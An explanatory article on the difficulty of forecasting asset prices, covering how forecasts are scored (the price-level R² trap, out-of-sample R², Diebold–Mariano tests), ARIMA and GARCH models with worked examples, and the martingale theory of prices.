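# Why financial prices are hard to forecast: non-stationarity, weak signals and the limits of ARIMA and GARCH models

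## Prices, returns and how a forecast is scored

Statistical forecasting of asset prices uses past data, mainly past prices, to estimate what a share, stock index, currency or commodity will do next. Whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, will rise or fall tomorrow is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. The size of the move is easier to predict because turbulent days cluster together, as do quiet ones, so the last few weeks give some indication of how large tomorrow's move will be. Statisticians use ARIMA models to forecast the value of a series and GARCH models to forecast its variability.

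How good these forecasts look depends heavily on what they predict and how they are scored, and much published work gets the scoring wrong.

### From prices to returns

The return is the percentage change in an asset's price over a period. If $P_t$ is the closing price on day $t$, the simple return is $P_t/P_{t-1} - 1$ and the log return is $\ln P_t - \ln P_{t-1}$. For small moves the two are nearly equal, as an invented week of prices shows:

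| Day | Price | Simple return | Log return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 102 | +2.00% | +1.98% |
| 2 | 103 | +0.98% | +0.98% |
| 3 | 101 | −1.94% | −1.96% |
| 4 | 100 | −0.99% | −1.00% |
| 5 | 103 | +3.00% | +2.96% |

Log returns are convenient because they add up over time. The five in the table sum to 2.96%, the log return for the whole week. The simple returns sum to 3.05%, although the price rose by 3%.

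Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period, here about 2.0% a day. Variance is its square. If returns on different days are unrelated, their variances add, so volatility over $k$ days is the daily figure times $\sqrt{k}$. A daily volatility of 2.0% is therefore roughly 32% over a year of 252 trading days.

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own past. At lag one, it measures how each day's return correlates with the previous day's, and a value well away from zero would help forecast the next return. In the table it is −0.01, but five returns are too few to draw a conclusion. Returns with zero autocorrelation can still have a pattern in their size. As a simplified example, suppose a fair coin decides the sign of each day's return, while the size is 0.5% in calm months and 2% in rough ones. Nobody can forecast the direction, and the returns have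 no autocorrelation, but anyone who notices which kind of month it is can forecast the size.

A random walk is a series whose next value is its present value plus an unpredictable step. In the strict textbook version, every step comes from the same distribution. A looser version, better suited to markets, allows the size of the steps to vary and requires only that their average not depend on the past. If the average step is not zero, the walk has drift. For asset prices, forecasters usually apply the model to the logarithm of the price, so that a step is a percentage change. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, found that the S&P 500's monthly closes from January 1950 to July 2009 had an average log change of 0.57%, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. The drift adds up to a substantial gain over a lifetime, but in any one month it is small compared with the typical variation.

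A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Most statistical forecasting methods assume that a series can be made at least approximately stationary by some transformation, according to Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*. Prices themselves are not stationary. A random walk has no level to which it returns, and the range of values it might reach widens over time. Nau's plots also show that monthly changes in the S&P 500, measured in index points, are far larger at the end of the sample than at the start, simply because the index is higher. Measured in logs, the changes stay mostly within about 5% in either direction for sixty years, apart from some more volatile periods and occasional crashes.

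That is the main reason forecasters model returns. *Financial Machine Learning*, a survey by Kelly and Xiu (2023), adds that returns remove uninteresting differences of scale, so a $5 share and a $500 share can go into one model. Price levels also cause a practical problem, because a flexible model trained only on index values between 1,000 and 4,000 has little basis for a forecast at 6,000. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, by Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), illustrates this with machine-learning models on a steadily rising series. A 1% return is the same number at either level. Returns are only closer to stationary, though, since their volatility changes and their average may change as well.

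### The price-level trap

The simplest forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price. Forecasters call it the naive, persistence or no-change forecast, and it is the best possible forecast for a random walk without drift. It gives no indication of whether the price will rise or fall, yet it scores very well when accuracy is measured on price levels.

Forecasts in this setting are usually scored by R², which is one minus the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the series from its mean. In Econbrowser's *On R-squared and economic prediction*, the economist James Hamilton regressed each month's S&P 500 on the previous month's, from 1953 to 2013, and got an R² of 0.997. The R² is high because the denominator is so large. In December 2013 the index stood at 1,808 against a sample mean of 459, a squared distance of about 1.8 million (the post drops a digit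 and prints 182,000), while the average squared error was about 625.

Hamilton then subtracted last month's price from both sides of the equation, so that the regression explained the change in price:

$$P_t = a + bP_{t-1} + e_t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P_t - P_{t-1} = a + (b-1)P_{t-1} + e_t$$

This is the same model, with the same forecasts and the same error $e_t$ in every month, but its R² is almost zero because its squared errors are now compared with the squared monthly changes. The effect is not limited to series that trend upward, as stock prices do. Ten-year Treasury yields in 2013 were not far from their level in the 1950s, and Hamilton's R² for them was 0.992 on levels and 0.136 on changes.

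A high R² on price levels means little. For a driftless random walk of $n$ steps with constant variance, the average squared distance from the sample mean is about $n/6$ times the variance of one step. The naive forecast is always wrong by exactly one step, so its R² on levels is roughly $1 - 6/n$. That is about 0.99 for a random walk of 1,000 days, though the value varies a good deal between individual series. A longer sample pushes R² closer to one without any gain in forecasting skill.

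Neural networks easily learn to copy the latest price, because doing so can remove most of the error in predicting a price level. *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports an R² of 0.97 for a network on General Electric's closing price, but the forecasts trail the actual price, and the same network gave a quite different result on returns. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) examined which inputs drove each machine-learning forecast of the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, and found that the most recent price dominated all of them.

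Plots can also make a naive forecast look more accurate than it is. The forecast is the actual price curve shifted one day to the right, so the two lines nearly touch. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that people notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, whereas the error is the vertical gap on a given day.

The remedy is to include the naive forecast in the comparison, which many papers fail to do. *The Role of Deep Learning in Financial Asset Management* (2025) found that 73.4% of the publications it surveyed were about price forecasting, including commodity and electricity prices. Several of the studies it tabulates compare one network only with other learned models. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, report the naive forecast's results for daily S&P 500 closes from September 2021 to July 2025. Its correlation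 with the actual close was 0.9973. The square of that is about 0.995, close to what the formula above gives for noise of the same length. The regressions and neural networks they trained had slightly lower average correlations, between 0.9967 and 0.9972, though any of these would look impressive alone. The naive forecast's average error was also small, at 0.8%, but that is just the average size of a day's move.

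Sitaula and Opitz describe two other practices that make price forecasts look more accurate than they are. Some researchers smooth the price series before testing, so the model is scored against a smoother series than the prices anyone could trade at. Some train the same network many times and report the best run. They estimate that these practices, combined with the missing baseline, can lower the published typical error from about 55 index points to 34.

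### Out-of-sample R² and its benchmarks

A fairer score uses returns, uses data that played no part in fitting the model, and measures the forecast against a simple rival. Out-of-sample R² does all of this. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) gives it in the standard form:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the actual return, $\hat r_t$ is the model's forecast and $\bar r_t$ is the benchmark forecast, which may use only data available before date $t$. A value of 0.01 means the model's squared error was 1% smaller than the benchmark's. A negative value means the benchmark did better. This happens often with return forecasts, although the ordinary R² of a least-squares regression with an intercept cannot be negative on the data used to fit it.

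Two common benchmarks are a forecast of zero return (the random walk without drift) and the historical average (the mean of all returns up to that date). *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) is a standard reference for the second. The choice of benchmark can change a model's score. If Nau's monthly figures were the true mean and volatility, a model that forecast 0.57% every month would have an out-of-sample R² of about 1.8% against the zero forecast and 0% against a historical average equal to the true mean. For daily returns, the gap shrinks to about 0.1 percentage points because the mean is much smaller relative to volatility.

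The historical average is itself an estimate, so it is not always the stricter of the two benchmarks. Nau notes that ten years of S&P 500 data starting in late 1999, at the height of the dot-com bubble, would have given a downward trend. Anyone comparing published R² figures therefore needs to know both the benchmark and the period.

Forecasters cannot observe a single day's volatility directly, so they score volatility forecasts against an estimate calculated from returns.

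### Rolling evaluation and the Diebold–Mariano test

Forecasters test a model by moving through the data in order, so that each forecast uses only earlier data. They might fit the model on returns up to December 2009, forecast January 2010, record the error, add January's return to the data, forecast February, and continue to the end of the data. This is rolling evaluation, the usual form of a backtest, which runs a forecasting method over past data as if each date were the present. The fitting sample can grow at every step (an expanding window) or keep a fixed length by dropping its oldest observation (a rolling window). Kelly and Xiu recommend the fixed length when forecasters suspect that the market's behavior has changed, since old data may then describe a process that no longer exists. A fixed window leaves fewer observations to estimate from.

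Choosing the model's design requires the same discipline. The standard practice is to fit candidate models on one stretch of data, choose among them on a later stretch, and use the final test period only once. Information from the future can still leak in less obvious ways. Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it, and basing a forecast on full-day statistics when its users finish work at five, before those statistics are available.

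Even in a clean test, one forecast can beat another by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test takes two forecasts of the same series and, for each date, subtracts one squared error from the other. It then divides the average difference by its standard error, which is adjusted for autocorrelation where forecast periods overlap. A ratio above about 2 or below about −2 would rarely arise by chance. Sitaula and Opitz used the test on the averaged forecast of ten neural networks, which had a typical error of 53.90 index points against 53.16 for the naive forecast over 966 days. The statistic was 1.35, with a p-value of 0.18, so the difference was not statistically significant. This does not show that the forecasts are equally good, because noisy errors can hide a real difference for years.

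### One asset over time, or many assets against each other

Everything so far concerns time-series forecasting, which predicts what one asset will do next. Cross-sectional forecasting predicts which assets will do better than others over the same period, and a forecast can succeed at one task while failing at the other. Suppose a model forecasts returns of +2%, +1% and 0% for three stocks, which then return −1%, −2% and −3%. These are poor time-series forecasts, since each is three percentage points too high and the out-of-sample R² against zero is −0.93, but they rank the stocks perfectly. An investor who bought the first stock and sold the third short (borrowed and sold it, to buy it back later) would have gained two percentage points even though all three stocks fell.

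Cross-sectional forecasts have their own scores. *StockGPT* (2024), a paper on a generative model of stock returns, regresses the actual returns of all stocks on their forecasts separately for each day, then averages the slopes and R² values over the test period. A slope of 0.5 would mean that when the forecasts for two stocks differ by one percentage point, their actual returns differ by half a point on average. Other studies sort stocks by forecast and track a portfolio that holds the top group and shorts the bottom one.

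The amount of data also differs greatly. Kelly and Xiu note that a monthly record of the whole market has only several hundred observations, and that after researchers have used such a record a few times, it is hard to believe any test on it is still truly out-of-sample. A panel of individual stocks can have a few thousand times as many observations, but the gain in information is smaller because stocks tend to rise and fall together.

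## How ARIMA and GARCH models produce a forecast

ARIMA and GARCH are time-series models that forecast from the past values of a single series. Both are short formulas with a handful of coefficients. Once a forecaster has estimated these, computing the forecast takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The parts of an ARIMA model

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. Three whole numbers almost completely describe an ARIMA(p,d,q) model, as Nau explains in *Slides on ARIMA models*. Here p is the number of autoregressive terms, d is the number of times the forecaster differences the series, and q is the number of moving-average terms. The model may also include a constant.

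The first step, differencing, replaces each value with its change from the one before. Forecasters use it when a series wanders without returning to any level, as prices do. Differencing log prices once gives log returns, so a model of log prices usually has d = 1, and the same model written for returns has d = 0. "Integrated" refers to the reverse step, adding up the predicted changes to get a predicted price.

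If $w_t$ is the series after differencing, the rest of the model is

$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + e_t + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q}$$

The $\phi$ terms are the autoregression, and each multiplies a past value of the series. The $\theta$ terms are the moving average, and each multiplies a past error, which is the gap between the actual value and the model's forecast from one step earlier. The newest error, $e_t$, is unpredictable and averages zero. To make a forecast, the forecaster fills in the past values and errors and sets all future errors to zero.

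The moving-average part of an ARIMA model adjusts the forecast using past forecast errors. It has little to do with the rolling averages that traders draw on price charts. Take an ARIMA(0,1,1) model of a price with $\theta = -0.2$ and no constant. Yesterday it forecast 100 for today, and the price came in at 102, an error of +2. The forecast for tomorrow is 102 − 0.2 × 2 = 101.6. In effect, the model treats a fifth of each surprise as temporary. Averaging today's price and yesterday's forecast with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the same number. This is simple exponential smoothing, a popular method in business forecasting, which the textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* gives as equivalent to an ARIMA(0,1,1).

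With p and q both zero and d = 1, almost nothing remains:

$$P_{t+1} - P_t = e_{t+1}$$

The best forecast of $e_{t+1}$ is zero, so the forecast of the price tomorrow, or at any later horizon, is today's price. ARIMA(0,1,0) is the random walk, and its forecast is the naive forecast of the previous section. If an automatic ARIMA program selects this model for a share price, it has found no usable pattern in the price changes.

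Adding a constant gives a random walk with drift, whose forecast rises by the same amount each period. With Nau's monthly S&P 500 figures, the forecast for a year ahead is 12 × 0.57%, or 6.8%, above today's level in logs. The forecast error has a standard deviation of 4.2% × √12, or about 14.5%.

### Identification, estimation and checking

The usual procedure for building an ARIMA model is named after the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. O'Reilly's *Stochastic Model Building*, an extract from a later edition of their textbook, divides it into identification, estimation and diagnostic checking, which are repeated until the model is adequate.

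Identification means using the data to pick a small set of plausible models. The forecaster first transforms the series if its swings grow with its level, usually by taking logs, and differences it if its level still drifts. The forecaster then plots the autocorrelation at each lag and the partial autocorrelation, which is the correlation at a given lag after removing the effect of the shorter lags. The partial autocorrelations drop to zero after lag p in a pure autoregression with p terms, and the ordinary autocorrelations drop to zero after lag q in a pure moving average with q terms. Real plots are noisier, and many forecasters now let software compare candidate models with a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra coefficients.

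The forecaster estimates the coefficients that fit best, using least squares or maximum likelihood, and then checks the remaining errors. If the model has captured all the linear dependence, these errors should be white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another. If a pattern remains, the forecaster adds a term, then estimates and checks the model again.

A common check is the Ljung–Box test, which combines the first several autocorrelations into one statistic. In *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, Bollerslev (1987) applied it to 1,245 daily changes in the exchange rate between the British pound and the US dollar, from March 1980 to January 1985. Over ten lags the statistic was 7.64, below the 18.3 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test gave no reason to add an autoregressive or moving-average term, so the Box–Jenkins procedure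 would have stopped at a random walk.

### A return forecast worked by hand

Suppose that an analyst does find some dependence in a share's daily returns and settles on a first-order autoregression, AR(1), with a coefficient of 0.05 and a mean of zero:

$$r_{t+1} = 0.05\, r_t + e_{t+1}$$

If the share falls 2% today, the forecast for tomorrow is 0.05 × (−2%) = −0.1%. If daily volatility is 1% and errors are normally distributed, the actual return will be between roughly −2.1% and +1.9% on 95% of such days, and the probability of another fall is about 54%. That probability is higher than usual because today's move was unusually large. Averaged over all days, the forecast would have the same sign as the return 51.6% of the time.

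The R² is just as small. The variance of returns has two parts, the variance of the forecast and the variance of the error:

$$\text{Var}(r_{t+1}) = 0.05^2\,\text{Var}(r_t) + \text{Var}(e_{t+1})$$

Because the series is stationary, $r_{t+1}$ and $r_t$ have the same variance, so the forecast accounts for 0.05² = 0.25% of the variance of $r_{t+1}$ and the error accounts for the other 99.75%.

Even that figure assumes that the analyst knows the true coefficient. O'Reilly's *Forecasting*, another extract from the Box–Jenkins textbook, makes the same assumption for convenience, because estimation errors matter little unless the sample is small. For returns, even a year of daily data can be too small a sample, since the standard error of the estimate is about 0.06, which is larger than the coefficient itself.

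The forecast also fades quickly. To forecast two days ahead, the analyst puts tomorrow's forecast into the equation in place of tomorrow's return, which multiplies it by 0.05 again. The forecast for day $t+k$ is therefore $0.05^k \times r_t$. This gives −0.1% for tomorrow, −0.005% for the day after and −0.00025% for the day after that. The predicted effect of today's fall over all future days adds up to about −0.105%, nearly all of it tomorrow, so the forecast price drops by about 0.1% and then stays almost flat.

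Every ARIMA forecast of a stationary series settles in this way, at a speed that depends on the coefficients. *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* explains that, without a constant, long-term forecasts go to zero when d = 0 and to a fixed level when d = 1. A long-range ARIMA forecast of a share price is therefore normally a flat line or, with a constant, a sloping one.

### From ARCH to GARCH

The AR(1) forecast above had a range of about two percentage points either way. That range would have been the same in a quiet summer or a crash, because a standard ARIMA model assumes that the variance of its errors is constant given the past. The textbook chapter *GARCH Models* presents GARCH as a way to address this limitation, since changing volatility is more common than constant volatility in financial data.

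The returns in Bollerslev's pound series were uncorrelated, but the Ljung–Box statistic for the squared returns was 74.79, well above the same threshold of 18.3. Squaring a return removes its sign and leaves its size, so the sizes of the daily returns were related even though their directions were not.

*GARCH 101* (Engle, 2001) describes the rolling standard deviation as the main tool for tracking such changes before the 1980s. An analyst would compute the standard deviation of, say, the last 22 trading days and use it as the forecast for the next day. This method gives equal weight to each of those 22 days and none to earlier days.

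The economist Robert Engle's solution was to estimate the weights from the data. His model, which he published as *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation* (Engle, 1982), has the acronym ARCH. Heteroskedasticity means variance that is not constant, and "conditional" means given the past. For a return with a mean of zero, the model has two lines:

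$$r_t = \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha_1 r_t^2 + \alpha_2 r_{t-1}^2 + \dots + \alpha_q r_{t-q+1}^2$$

Here $z_t$ is a random shock with mean zero and variance one, and $\sigma_t$ is the volatility that scales it. Large recent returns of either sign raise the next period's variance, but the returns remain uncorrelated.

Engle first applied ARCH to British inflation. He fitted an ordinary regression to quarterly price rises from 1958 to 1977, then regressed the squared errors on their own past values, which is still a standard test for ARCH effects. The test was not significant with one lag but was with four. In the fitted ARCH model, the forecast standard deviation of quarterly inflation rose from about 0.6% in the late 1960s to 1.5% from 1974. The constant-variance regression had five errors of more than two standard deviations, not far above the 3.5 expected by chance,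 but all five fell between 1974 and 1976. The ARCH model had three such errors, and they were much more spread out.

Engle fixed the weights on the four lags at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and estimated only their overall scale. He suspected that estimating each weight freely would violate the model's constraints that no weight be negative and that the variance be finite. Daily returns make this problem worse because their volatility can stay high for months, so an ARCH model would need dozens of lags.

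Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, removed the need for them by adding past variances to the equation. The simplest version, GARCH(1,1), uses one squared return and one past variance:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha r_t^2 + \beta \sigma_t^2$$

Yesterday's variance was computed with the same equation, so it already includes the squared return of the day before, and so on back to the start of the data. GARCH(1,1) is therefore equivalent to an ARCH model with infinitely many lags, in which the weight on a squared return is multiplied by β for each day further back. With β = 0.90, a squared return from 22 trading days before the latest one has about a tenth of its weight. GARCH(1,1) produces this gradual decay with three coefficients, whereas an ARCH model would need dozens.

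### A volatility forecast worked by hand

Take returns in percent and set ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, which are typical of daily stock returns. Volatility has been 1%, so the current variance is 1. Then the market falls 4%:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = 0.02 + 0.08 \times 16 + 0.90 \times 1 = 2.20$$

The volatility forecast for the next day is √2.20, or about 1.48%. Other returns on the same day would have given these forecasts:

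| Today's return | Next day's variance | Next day's volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.96% |
| +1% or −1% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| +2% or −2% | 1.24 | 1.11% |
| +4% or −4% | 2.20 | 1.48% |

A GARCH forecast tends to rise quickly and fall slowly, because one large move can raise it by half in a day, while one quiet day lowers it by only 4%.

Engle describes the formula as a weighted average of three numbers: the long-run variance, the latest variance forecast and the latest squared return. The weights are 1 − α − β, β and α, here 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The long-run variance is ω/(1 − α − β), here 0.02/0.02 = 1. In his illustration, long-run volatility is 1%, and a trader forecast 2% for today and then saw a 3% move. Weighting the squares of these three numbers equally would give a forecast of 2.16% for tomorrow. The GARCH weights give 2.08%, because they put most of the weight on the previous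 forecast.

For longer horizons the forecaster repeats the calculation. Nobody has tomorrow's squared return yet, but its expected value is tomorrow's variance, so the forecaster puts that in its place. Each step then shrinks the gap between the forecast and the long-run variance by a factor of α + β:

$$E[\sigma^2_{t+k}] = \bar\sigma^2 + (\alpha+\beta)^{k-1}\,(\sigma^2_{t+1} - \bar\sigma^2)$$

Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance. After the 4% fall, the next day's variance is 1.20 above it, and the forecasts decline as follows:

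| Days ahead | Forecast variance | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.48% |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.45% |
| 22 | 1.79 | 1.34% |
| 35 | 1.60 | 1.27% |
| 100 | 1.16 | 1.08% |
| 252 | 1.01 | 1.00% |

The last column slightly overstates expected volatility. The variance forecasts are unbiased if the model is right, but *Forecasting Conditional Volatility from ARCH Models* notes that the square root of an expected variance is not the expected volatility.

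The sum α + β is the model's persistence. With a persistence of 0.98, the excess variance takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 ≈ 34 trading days, or about seven weeks, to halve, whereas the AR(1) return forecast lost 95% of its size in one day.

A small change in persistence changes the half-life a lot, from 14 days at 0.95 to 69 days at 0.99. Engle fitted the model to ten years of daily returns on a portfolio of American stocks and bonds, ending in March 2000, and got α = 0.077 and β = 0.905, which imply a half-life of about 38 days. Bollerslev's estimates for the pound, α = 0.057 and β = 0.921, imply about 31 days. If α + β reaches one, the model has no long-run variance to return to, and a shock raises the forecast for every future date. Bollerslev's sums for both the pound and the German mark were close enough to one that he suggested this version, integrated GARCH, as a possible simplification.

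The variance forecast for a month is the sum of the daily variance forecasts. For the 22 days after the 4% fall, the sum is 43.5, and its square root gives a monthly volatility of 6.6%. Multiplying the next day's volatility by √22 would give 7.0%, which is too high because volatility is expected to decline over the month. Using the long-run daily volatility of 1% would give only 4.7%, because it leaves out the effect of the fall.

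### How likelihood estimation works

Unlike the dependent variable in an ordinary regression, the variance in a GARCH equation is never observed. The model can still be fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the observed returns most probable.

The computer starts with trial values of ω, α and β and a starting variance, often the variance of the whole sample. It applies the GARCH formula day by day, which produces a variance forecast for every date. It then scores each forecast against the return that followed. With normally distributed shocks, the score for one day is, apart from a constant,

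$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma_t^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{r_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

The first term lowers the score when the variance forecast is high, and the second lowers it when the forecast is low relative to the squared return. If the return was 2%, the squared return is 4. A variance forecast of 1 then scores −2.00, a forecast of 4 scores −1.19, and a forecast of 16 scores −1.51. The computer adds up the scores over all days, adjusts the three coefficients and repeats until the total stops rising.

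The forecaster then checks the GARCH model much as in the last Box–Jenkins step, but looks for remaining patterns in the size of returns. The forecaster divides each return by its forecast volatility, and if the model fits, the squares of the results should be uncorrelated. In Engle's portfolio, the first autocorrelation of the squared returns was 0.210 before this division and 0.005 after it. This check uses the same data as the fitting, so evidence of how accurate GARCH forecasts are on new data comes from backtests.

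### Asymmetry and fat tails

GARCH(1,1) squares the return, so a 4% rise and a 4% fall have the same effect on its volatility forecast. In stock markets, however, falls tend to precede higher volatility than rises of equal size. Fischer Black (1976) offered a well-known explanation based on debt. Suppose a company's assets are worth 100 and it owes 50, so its shares are worth 50. A 1% change in the assets' value moves the shares by 2%. If the assets fall to 80, the shares are worth 30, and a 1% change in the assets' value now moves them by 2.7%. Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle (1993), in *On the Relation between the Expected Value and the Volatility*, add an explanation that does not depend on debt. If investors lower their estimate of a company's future cash flows but the uncertainty about those cash flows does not shrink in proportion, there is more risk per dollar of share price.

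Their model, now called GJR after their initials, adds a term that switches on after a fall:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + (\alpha + \gamma I_t)\, r_t^2 + \beta \sigma_t^2$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if the return was negative and 0 otherwise. (The 1993 paper puts the switch on positive returns, which is the same model with different coefficients.) With invented values of α = 0.03 and γ = 0.10, and ω and β as before, a 4% fall from 1% volatility gives a forecast of 1.73%, and a 4% rise gives 1.18%. The symmetric model gave 1.48% for both.

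Nelson (1991), in *Conditional Heteroskedasticity in Asset Returns*, had already proposed exponential GARCH, or EGARCH, partly to deal with the same asymmetry. It models the logarithm of the variance:

$$\ln \sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \beta \ln \sigma_t^2 + \gamma z_t + \alpha\,(|z_t| - E|z_t|)$$

The equation includes both the shock $z_t$ and its absolute value, and a negative γ makes price falls raise volatility more than price rises do. Nelson also objected that GARCH needs constraints on its coefficients that estimates often violate. Modelling the logarithm of the variance avoids this problem, because the variance is then positive whatever the coefficients are.

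In monthly US stock returns from 1951 to 1989, Glosten and colleagues found that an unexpected rise slightly lowered the next month's variance, which in a model without logs could in principle push the variance below zero. In Nelson's earlier daily data, large rises and large falls both raised volatility, but falls raised it more. Volatility also appeared less persistent in Glosten and colleagues' data when the model allowed rises and falls to have different effects. The correlation between one month's fitted variance and the next was about 0.90 in the symmetric model and 0.49 in the asymmetric one. The estimated half-life of a volatility shock therefore depends partly on the forecaster's choice of model.

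The modeller must also choose a distribution for the shocks. GARCH produces some extreme returns even if every shock is normal, because it mixes calm days with turbulent ones. In the worked example the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 4.4, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Real returns usually have heavier tails than this mixing can explain. Bollerslev therefore replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which has an extra coefficient, the degrees of freedom, that sets how common extreme shocks are. His estimate for the pound corresponds to about eight degrees of freedom. At that value, a move of more than four times the forecast volatility should happen about once in 2.3 years of trading, compared with about once in 63 years if the shocks were normal.

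The assumed distribution of shocks matters most for estimates of rare losses. Engle used a single GARCH volatility forecast for March 24, 2000, to calculate the loss on a $1 million portfolio that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. The estimate was $33,977 assuming normally distributed shocks and $39,996 using the distribution of the portfolio's own past shocks.

### Combining the models, and what they assume

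Forecasters often combine the two kinds of model, using an ARMA equation (an ARIMA model without the differencing) for the mean return and a GARCH equation for the variance of its errors. Akgiray (1989) found that a first-order autoregression with GARCH(1,1) errors described daily stock returns well. With the coefficients used above, a 4% fall in price when volatility is 1% gives a mean forecast of 0.05 × (−4%) = −0.2% and a volatility forecast of 1.48% for the next day. If shocks are normal, the 95% range for that day's return is roughly −3.1% to +2.7%.

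The GARCH part widens the range but does not indicate which end of it is more likely. In Bollerslev's words, large moves tend to follow large moves, "but of unpredictable sign." If anything, the higher volatility makes the direction harder to predict. A mean forecast of −0.2% would imply a 58% chance of another fall if volatility were still 1%, but it implies a 55% chance at 1.48%.

One extension, GARCH-in-mean, lets the variance forecast shift the return forecast, on the theory that investors demand a higher return when risk is higher. Economists disagree even on the sign of the effect. Glosten and colleagues list studies that found a positive relation and others that found a negative one, and their own estimate was weakly negative.

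All these forecasts depend on assumptions that fitting the model does not guarantee. The coefficients are fixed, so values estimated from the last ten years are assumed to hold tomorrow. In an ARIMA model, the mean depends linearly on the past, so a 2% fall has twice the effect of a 1% fall and an equal and opposite effect to a 2% rise. The model would therefore capture a pattern that appeared only after large falls, or only in turbulent months, weakly or not at all.

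GARCH lets variance change from day to day but assumes that it returns to a constant long-run level, so a GARCH series with α + β below one is stationary. The model allows for a few months of turbulence, but a permanent rise in market volatility would violate this assumption. Statistical tests on past prices give some evidence of whether changes in volatility are temporary or permanent.

In the standard version, the variance also depends only on past returns, so the GARCH forecast is the same whether or not a central bank is due to announce an interest-rate decision tomorrow. Forecasters can add outside variables to the equation, as Glosten and colleagues did with the interest rate and separate adjustments for January and October. They can also drop the assumption that past data determine tomorrow's variance exactly. Engle and Patton (2007), in *What good is a volatility model?*, put GARCH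 in the class of models that compute variance directly from observable data. The other class includes stochastic volatility models, in which volatility is a hidden process with random shocks of its own.

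## Theory: how much of a return can be predicted, and how much data it takes

ARIMA and GARCH models pick up whatever patterns exist in past returns, but they don't explain why those patterns should exist. Economic theory gives a strong reason to expect almost no pattern in the direction of returns, but no similar reason to expect their size to be unpredictable. Statistical theory shows how much data a forecaster needs to find the little predictability that remains.

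### Why anticipated prices are hard to forecast

The classic argument comes from Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965). It is easiest to follow for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. Suppose traders set today's futures price equal to their best estimate of what the commodity will cost on the delivery date, using everything they know. The price then changes only when they learn something new, so they cannot predict the change from what they already know.

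In an invented example, wheat will cost 120 at delivery if there is a drought and 90 if there is not. The chance of a drought is one in three, so the futures price is 100. Next week's weather forecast is equally likely to raise that chance to one in two or lower it to one in six, which would move the price to 105 or 95. The average of 105 and 95 is 100, so the expected change is zero. If the average were 103, traders would already have reason to value the contract at 103.

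In symbols, let $X$ be the price at delivery and $E_t$ the average over what might happen, given the information available on day $t$. Then

$$E_t[P_{t+1}] = E_t\big[E_{t+1}[X]\big] = E_t[X] = P_t$$

A martingale is a series whose expected next value is its present value. It is the looser kind of driftless random walk, whose steps may vary in size. Samuelson concluded that price changes are uncorrelated with earlier price changes, though not necessarily independent of them. He extended the result to prices that rise at a constant average percentage rate. The same reasoning applies to a share whose price equals the expected discounted value of its future dividends.

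The price of the commodity itself can be highly predictable. If wheat is always cheaper after the harvest, buyers and sellers already agree on a lower price for delivery after the harvest, and that price doesn't fall further just because the harvest arrives.

The proof assumes that traders' estimates are right on average. The usual defense is competition. If a public forecast showed that a share would rise 2% tomorrow, traders would buy it today until most of the rise had happened. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, contrasts this with the weather, which does not change in response to a forecast. But trading costs limit this process. The AR(1) model in the previous section predicted a further fall of 0.1% after a 2% fall. Nobody who pays more than 0.1% to sell and buy back would trade on that alone, so a pattern of this size could last.

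### Why the size of moves stays predictable

In the wheat example, the weather forecast also helps predict volatility. If next week's forecast is dry, the price goes to 105 and then ends at 120 or 90 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 15. If it is wet, the price goes to 95 and then ends at 120 with probability one in six or at 90 with probability five in six, with a standard deviation of about 11. The expected change after the forecast is zero in both cases. A trader who has seen the forecast knows that the remaining move will tend to be larger after a dry forecast, but doesn't know its direction. Noguer i Alonso points out that GARCH models have the same structure.

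Competition does not remove this kind of predictability. A trader who expects a large move in an unknown direction has no obvious reason to buy the share rather than sell it. She can instead buy options, which give the right to trade at a fixed price later and are worth more when volatility is high. If enough traders do so, option prices rise until they reflect the expected volatility, but the share still moves as much as before. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, suggested working backward from option prices to the volatility that traders expect.

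### Predictable returns that compensate for risk

Volatility forecasts can also affect expected returns because investors want compensation for holding risky assets. This compensation, the expected return above the risk-free rate, is called the risk premium. If the premium on shares rises from 5% to 8% a year, perhaps in a recession, prices fall at once and then grow faster on average. Samuelson's result allows for a constant average gain, but a premium that varies over time makes returns partly predictable. In *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, Sims (1980) starts from the point that asset prices in a competitive market need not be martingales.

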